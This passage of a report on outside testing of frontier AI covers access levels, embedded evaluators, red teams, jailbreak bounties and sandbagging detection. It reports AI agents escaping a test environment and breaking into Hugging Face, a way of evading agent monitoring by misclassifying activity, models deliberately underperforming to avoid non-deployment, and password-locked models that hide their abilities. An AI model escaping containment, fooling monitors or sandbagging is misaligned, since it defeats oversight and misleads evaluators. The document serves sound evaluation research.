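Outside tests are also more credible. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that developers cannot report only their best runs if outsiders can repeat the tests. When the capability is dangerous, developers are tempted instead to report only the runs where the model did worst, and repeat tests by outsiders guard against that too. Outsiders can repeat the tests only if the developer keeps the tested version available after newer ones replace it.

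### Three levels of access

The same paper, which Jacob Charnock and four co-authors published in January 2026, separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it and time. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings and lets evaluators train it on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internal workings. The paper combines these into three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level below.

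| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Elicitation it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, readable reasoning, earlier snapshots, a helpful-only version, filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Prompting, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts |
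| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities | Tool and inference settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Training for the dangerous task, direct measurement of rare answers |
| AL3 | Full view of internal activity, training towards an objective the evaluator chooses | Full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Searching the model's internal workings for hidden abilities, building on the developer's best set-up |

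Token probabilities help with rare answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has only a 9.5% chance ($1 - 0.9999^{1000}$) of seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of an answer made up of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ directly:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

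Each factor is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The method works only if the evaluator can write down the answer in advance, so it is of little use for a network attack that could succeed in thousands of ways.

Fine-tuning matters more for maximum capability, because an evaluator with AL1 cannot match a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model. AL1 may be enough if the adversary is a criminal using the public product, but a developer worried about theft should offer at least AL2. Evaluators can download open-weight models and get all of AL3's access to the model without asking, but they still lack the developer's test records and training data.

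White-box methods have revealed dangerous capabilities in open models that prompting missed. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January. The paper suggests AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation, as it does for any model near a capability threshold. But it considers only AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. Until developers offer more access, decisions that rely on outside AL2 tests need a safety margin for what AL3 might have revealed.

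The authors believe their levels match three standards of access in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

### The shortage of time and money

All three levels call for at least 20 business days, but evaluators often get much less. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or rerun failed tests. METR's elicitation procedure consists largely of such work, so a very short test may mostly measure how well an old scaffold suits a new model.

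Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators, the release may be delayed, and the model may change enough in 20 days that the public gets a different version from the one evaluated. Token probabilities can partly compensate for shorter access by giving precise estimates from fewer samples, but an evaluator can't use them to find out why an agent keeps crashing.

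Evaluators' budgets are harder to compare, because the published terms seldom include them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will accept no payment for the six-week project and that OpenAI will cover the computing costs. The announcement gives no limit in tokens or dollars, although long tests can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Refusing payment from the developer avoids a conflict of interest that experiments have studied in pollution audits, but someone else then has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

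### How far academic testing lags

Most academic researchers have only the access that any customer can buy, and many test models no longer the best available. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor screened 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested language models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the models tested in these papers with the strongest public model at the time of testing, using an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150.

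Among the 12,668 papers the researchers could compare, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not give test dates, so the researchers often had to estimate them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may reflect more careful work, or the estimated dates may have inflated the 10.45-point figure.

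The papers also contain little information about how hard the researchers tried. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Small shortfalls in a set-up can compound. If each of nine choices keeps 90% of the model's performance, together they keep only $0.9^9$, or 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration, since in practice the choices interact and a larger budget can partly make up for a weak scaffold.

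The audit is only indirect evidence about safety evaluators, because they often get new models before release. It matters more to officials who look up published research to learn what AI can do. About half of the papers' abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, so a weak result from an old model can look like a limit of the technology. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for model access and to give grants only to researchers who disclose their set-ups.

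### Embedded evaluators

Even an evaluator with plenty of time cannot examine a developer's internal systems by sending prompts to a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped the restricted environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

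An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, who usually works in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes METR's work at Anthropic in March as the first case. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Changing one software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

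METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

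More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) the same month. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They say developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. They also want evaluators to keep their funding after an unflattering report and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

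Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The developer could redact sensitive details but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish its response to the recommendations.

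Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its claims about its model's safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it in internal use, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

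OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the company's first assessors as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an effort by six people over four months, or about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's effort at Anthropic.

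| Project | Evaluators | Question | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee for three weeks | Can internal agents evade monitoring? | Covered only some monitoring systems |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research for six days | How did agents behave in the Hugging Face incident? | No access to query the model involved |
| OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six Apollo staff for four months | Do models try to subvert their developer, and would anyone notice? | Findings from conversations with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
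| OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce staff for six weeks | Do OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | No publication of results about internal-only models |

Critics doubt that this is what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

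### What embedded evaluators would need to test capability

These projects mostly concern misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and the safeguards on internal use, and none is an attempt to find the most a model can do. METR's next project at OpenAI comes closest to that. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will run "elicitation experiments" on snapshots from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But these experiments are meant to draw out misaligned behaviour, not to measure how well the model could help someone build a weapon.

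Apollo's design could cover maximum capability if the developer added a claim such as "Nobody with this adversary's resources can get the model over the threshold." The evaluators could disprove this with a single run that crosses the threshold within those resources. If they didn't find one, they could still check whether the developer's evidence supports the claim, for example by comparing the developer's token budget with the adversary's resources.

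To try to disprove the claim themselves, the evaluators would need control of a helpful-only model that they could fine-tune and of more computing power than the adversary would use. They would also need specialists in biology or hacking, which a team chosen for alignment work may not have. Test tasks are harder to keep private on site because the evaluators may have to use the developer's devices, as Transluce will.

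Independent evaluators would have to finish before the safety decision and give their results to someone other than the developer's managers. Transluce's agreement would be a poor template because it bars publication of any results about internal-only models, and a model awaiting a release decision may still be internal-only. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

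### Whether developers act on the findings

Outside elicitation changes a safety decision only if someone acts on it. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

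Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

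The companies may have acted on findings without saying so publicly. A company counted as responding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies may also have good reason not to disclose a security flaw. The study shows how rarely an outsider can confirm that a finding made a difference, which is still a serious weakness if the public is supposed to rely on these evaluations. Anyone assigning elicitation to outsiders could require the developer to answer each significant finding in writing.

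Casper also co-authored the access-levels paper and the GovAI paper, and signed the Evaluator Forum's letter. Several other signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit if the letter's demands were met. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker support for outside access than agreement among separate groups would be.

### Security, capacity and goodwill

Developers worry that more access will expose their weights and trade secrets. This concern is reasonable because researchers have used token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and white-box access might let someone recover parts of the weights. The usual proposal is to run the tests through an interface on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave, or to bring the evaluators on site. Remote evaluators need credentials that could be stolen, while visitors can work on company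 devices in a locked room. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who agree not to join a competitor for a time could be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to join one immediately.

These measures protect the model's weights better than the knowledge gained from testing. An evaluator who gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon has created something dangerous and learned how to do it again. That is a reason to vet evaluators and store their results securely, but the developer's own testers pose the same problem.

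The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to move staff from pre-release testing to embedded work, so the new alignment projects could leave fewer people to measure dangerous capabilities. They suggest standard contracts and shared methods, and expect growing demand to increase the supply of evaluators. Standard contracts would shorten negotiations, but a new evaluator still needs years of training in virology or network security. The Evaluator Forum's request for several organisations at each company would worsen the shortage in the meantime.

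Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. Apart from duties in instruments such as the EU Code and the Illinois law, developers largely decide whom to admit and what to show them. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether they get any further access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce's main protection is the right to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Such a report would show that a developer had not cooperated, but the test it refused would still not have been run.

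One suggestion from Charnock and colleagues would make this dependence worse. To reassure developers about legal and reputational risks, they propose exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A developer could use such a clause to suppress a score above a threshold. An evaluator that accepts such a clause should at least insist on the right to announce that the developer withdrew, and when.

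Some repetition of the developer's own tests is useful, though a developer might also object to it as duplicated work. Rerunning a small sample can reveal a faulty installation or a selective report. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders check whether the internal tests are good measures of the relevant capabilities and risks, which need not involve rerunning them all. The evaluators can then spend most of their budget on set-ups that the developer did not try.

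### Government institutes, non-profits and firms

UK AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, and that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. A government institute does not need money from developers or donors. It can also consult intelligence and defence agencies, which may know what a hostile group can already do and which steps in making a weapon usually stop amateurs. That knowledge would help testers decide what resources to assume an adversary has, and much of it is too secret to share with a nonprofit.

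The same secrecy makes the institute's work harder to check. A government may also have its own interests in the result, because it buys AI systems, wants its domestic companies to succeed and may want hacking tools. Official status doesn't guarantee access either. UK AISI was one of the two evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Non-profits are freer to publish and to choose their questions, but they too need permission to test closed models before release. METR lists its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, whereas it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. If a developer publishes a model's weights and reports nothing about elicitation, such a test may be the only detailed evidence available, although it usually comes after release.

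Firms can pay for more staff by charging fees, but they may have other business with the developers they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessment, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but under the Evaluator Forum's conditions, a firm that does significant commercial work for a developer can't be that developer's embedded evaluator. Employees' investments can also create conflicts, and Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

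## Giving the task to adversarial red teams

An adversarial red team has a simpler goal than an evaluator because it needs only one success. Red teams are therefore good at disproving safety claims. If a developer reports that nobody can get a working exploit from its model and a red team gets one, the claim is false, however many other attempts failed. But one success shows only that the success rate $c(s)$ is above zero for one set-up. The model might succeed in half of all attempts or in one of ten thousand, and a safety decision may depend on the rate.

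### Getting past safeguards or finding the limit

People use "red teaming" both for getting past a model's safeguards and for finding the most it can do without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that developers need to test models without safeguards to find dangerous abilities, and with safeguards to see whether the protections work. According to the article, most companies report only one of the two.

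How easily a red team gets past a model's filters does not show how dangerous the model is. The team may get past them easily and find that the model can't do anything dangerous. If the team fails, the model could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who steals the weights, because the thief will not face those filters. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, can also make its answers worse. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which jailbreaks reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. A team that works only through jailbreaks may therefore underestimate what a thief could do with the weights.

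A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, specialists used one to try biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which it uses to stress-test safeguards. The work requires knowledge of biology but not skill at tricking a model.

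An adversary is still necessary when the release depends on safeguards. A developer that already accepts that its model is dangerous needs to know whether attackers can get past the safeguards, and it can't learn that by testing a helpful-only model. Removing refusals also doesn't improve a poor set-up, so an adversary can help by looking for scaffolds and tools that the developer never tried. Finally, the helpful-only version may be defective, as Anthropic's may have been in its biology tests of Mythos 5.1. A red team that got better results from the ordinary version would expose the fault.

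UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 required skill at both bypassing safeguards and building scaffolds. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, and built a custom scaffold to strengthen the attack. OpenAI concludes that safeguard tests can understate the danger if they leave out tools that real attackers would build, and overstate it if they allow too large a budget.

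### Experts, bounties and competitions

Contracted experts usually earn the same whether they succeed or fail. OpenAI, for example, offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. A developer that contracts experts also knows who tried and for how long, which makes a failure easier to interpret.

Expert teams can report both that an attack succeeded and how much effort it took. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable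 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A decision-maker can compare these figures with the time and money available to the chosen adversary.

GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood only the attacks in that test. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had made the model help with cyberattacks.

A public bounty pays only for success. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants receive free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards. Anthropic chooses the questions, so the bounty tests protections against dangers the company already knows about and offers no reward for discovering an ability it had not considered.

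An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports how many people tried and how hard. Suppose a skilled researcher thinks 100 hours of work would give them a 5% chance of winning the full $35,000. The expected pay is $17.50 an hour, so the people most likely to succeed may not take part.

Anthropic also grades the submissions at its own discretion. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has since fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to play down the severity of what researchers find, and that it is unclear whether these agreements let a researcher warn another company with the same problem. They prefer Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but requires no such agreement and allows coordinated publication. They want developers to publish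 their grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic's published terms support their description of its bounty.

Competitions reach many more people. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the company has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 contests since September 2024. In its contest of 16–27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

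A competition with so many attempts can estimate a success rate, which a small red team usually cannot. The rate still depends on who takes part, and only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model.

### What thirty failures prove

Suppose a red team makes $n$ independent attempts, each with the same chance $p$ of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

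$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 approximates $-\ln 0.05$, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 30 failures, the upper bound is about 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). At that rate, an attacker making another 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

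The contest results show how easily a small test can miss a weakness. If every attempt on GPT-6.1 Terra had a 0.3% chance of success, a team that made 30 attempts would have a 91% chance of failing every time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent. Thirty small variations on three ideas may amount to little more than three attempts, and after three failures the exact upper bound is 63%. Testers should therefore report how many different approaches they tried as well as how many prompts they sent.

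The result applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Three-quarters of Gray Swan's participants broke nothing, and a red team of people like them could fail hundreds of times against a model that the other participants break regularly. More attempts by the same people would not correct this, so the developer has to recruit testers with the skills of the adversary it has named.

Similar reasoning works for hours of effort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and testers find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the upper bound on that rate is about one per 1,000 hours. A crowd as large as Gray Swan's could put in 1,000 hours in less than 15 minutes each. Most members would be less skilled than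 Anthropic's testers, but Anthropic thought that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### When a success overstates the danger

A red team also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Riegler and colleagues tested this by having five small AI models attack two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attackers shared a record of what had worked and built new attacks from the highest-scoring old ones. They made 225 attacks on each target, using three kinds of harmful request. Each target judged the other's answers.

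The automated judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One researcher then read all 90 of those answers and found no actionable harmful content. Some were refusals that the judge had misclassified as compliance because they were neatly structured. Others interpreted the request in a harmless way or gave general educational information. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 137 successes, and the researcher found that 103 of those answers were harmful, which is 45.8% of all attacks on that model.

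The attackers' apparent success rate against Claude rose from 6.7% early in the run to 46.7% later, although the researcher found no harmful answers at any stage. The system kept whatever scored well with the judge, so it became better at producing answers that the judge wrongly scored as harmful. People who compete for a bounty could do the same if the grader rewards answers that merely look dangerous.

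A serious weakness of the manual review is that a single annotator read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can measure whether a second reader would have agreed. Riegler and colleagues also ran three automated graders with a published scoring guide. The graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial compliance. All three still rated GPT-4o's answers as harmful more often, so the difference between the models is better supported than the figure of zero for Claude. Newer models have since replaced both targets, and the experiment does not estimate how current models would perform.

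A regulator that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them. A safety decision therefore needs an expert to check the answers that apparently successful jailbreaks produced. For a high-stakes finding, two experts should read the answers separately and record their judgments, without knowing whether the red team will be paid for the result.

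### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an outside finding led to the withdrawal of two models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

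Amazon's chief executive met White House officials shortly afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the finding showed. CyberScoop reports that officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen involved minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

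At Anthropic's request, the security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used known flaws and others they had planted, and that the model had done ordinary defensive work. Moussouris was also campaigning for the government to lift the controls. Axios reported that another security expert, Alex Stamos, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

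Both sides accepted that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. They disagreed about how much of that ability an attacker could reach through Fable 5. Amazon had shown that someone could get past the safeguards, but that did not prove the same method would give access to the model's most dangerous skills.

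Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, all weaker than Fable 5, found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

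The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards before the models' full return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders would need CAISI's report to check that description, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

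### What an agreed baseline would have settled

A baseline describes what attackers can already do with available tools. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on one in advance, they could have given Amazon's tasks to other public models with an equivalent scaffold before deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5. If the results had matched Anthropic's, officials would have known that this finding gave attackers little or nothing new.

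In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that works this way. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds no capability scores 0, whatever its other features. The same output can score differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. That would have been a serious finding in December 2021, but it would score 0 now because every scanner detects the flaw.

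Such a scale would not have shown whether someone could extend Amazon's method to more dangerous tasks. Finding out would have required more red-teaming, with the models either available or withdrawn in the meantime. A moving baseline is also flawed, because if every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, each can report that a jailbreak adds nothing new while attackers' tools improve every month. Reviewers should therefore also compare findings with a fixed capability threshold.

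The parties would also need to agree on who does the grading. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a shared rating system. Under that proposal, the developers in the Forum would write the rules for judging flaws in their own products. A red team paid for severe findings has the opposite conflict of interest. An independent evaluator with no stake in the bounty could rerun the red team's successful set-ups on the tested model and the baseline models, and measure how often each set-up works.

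## Checking for deliberate underperformance

A better scaffold, a larger budget or a more skilled red team can raise a score that is low by accident. They may not raise it if somebody has trained the model to fail, or if the model fails on purpose. Both are called sandbagging, and the transcripts of a sandbagging model can look much like those of a model that lacks the ability.

### Three explanations for the same low score

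Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer may have put too little effort into the test, either because it was in a hurry or because it benefited from a low score. An outsider with ordinary access to the model can show this by trying harder and getting a higher score. The developer's logs may also contain evidence of it.

The developer may instead have tuned the model to fail those tasks. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this with Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. The best evidence would be the training records, which would include the examples that taught the model to fail, and any earlier snapshots that did better on the same tasks, but the developer holds both. An outsider who can fine-tune the model can check indirectly, because a score that rises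 sharply after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

Such a leap does not prove fraud. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer can hide an ability by mistake, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that only suppresses it. An investigator would need access to the developer's records or staff to find out what it intended.

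The model may also deliberately underperform without having been trained to, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. The training records would then contain no examples of deliberate failure. The evidence would be in the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes while working out an answer), its internal activity, or a difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use. The developer can examine all of these, but outsiders depend on what the developer shares unless the model's weights are public.

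Refusals are easier to deal with because testers can see them. On one test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. Testers can't make the same correction for wrong answers unless they know which ones were deliberate.

### Models told to fail

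Early experiments gave models a reason to underperform and measured whether they did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the 2024 work of van der Weij and colleagues, who told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it readily got right under control instructions.

*Lessons from a Chimp* describes another experiment, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics. They also told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it had without this warning, and in its reasoning it mentioned the need to underperform.

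These experiments showed that models can underperform selectively, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would do unprompted. Van der Weij's model was following an instruction. The mathematics model had to infer that failing would serve its goal, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To find out whether a method recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model that definitely has one. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by password-locking them. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. If $x$ is a problem, $y$ the answer the model learns to give and $w$ the password, the training set is

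$$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(w + x + w,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\},$$

where $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models that supply the answers. Anyone without the password sees only the weak performance. The researchers can use the password to measure the full ability, and then check how much of it a method recovers without the password.

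Researchers trained small models to hide their ability on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice and code-criticism tasks. When a task called for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each demonstration contains so little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used.

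Reinforcement learning could also recover most of the ability when the researchers had only mediocre demonstrations but could recognise good answers, though it worked less well when the demonstrations were too poor. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because a model's hidden ability might exceed anything the available experts can demonstrate.

In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* tested models whose abilities were harder to recover. Some were circuit-broken as well as password-locked, so their internal activity also changed when the password was missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

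Researchers are still looking for methods that don't require demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a locked model's internal activity in normal use with its activity when the tester writes the opening of the answer. Supplying the opening recovers part of the ability, and the comparison helps locate the components that suppress the rest. Testers need access to the model's internals, so a customer using a closed model could not use this method.

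### The UK detection exercise

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, made the problem more realistic by having one team hide the sandbagging and another look for it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

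Two of the five models were deliberately underperforming. Cedar, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, imitated a much smaller Llama model on many tests unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were not underperforming deliberately, but the red team had made them confusing. One overused double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third, Yew, was a small model padded to look larger.

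The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the honest models, and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, because it could win only by putting that probability at 90% or more for sandbagging models and at 50% or less for honest ones.

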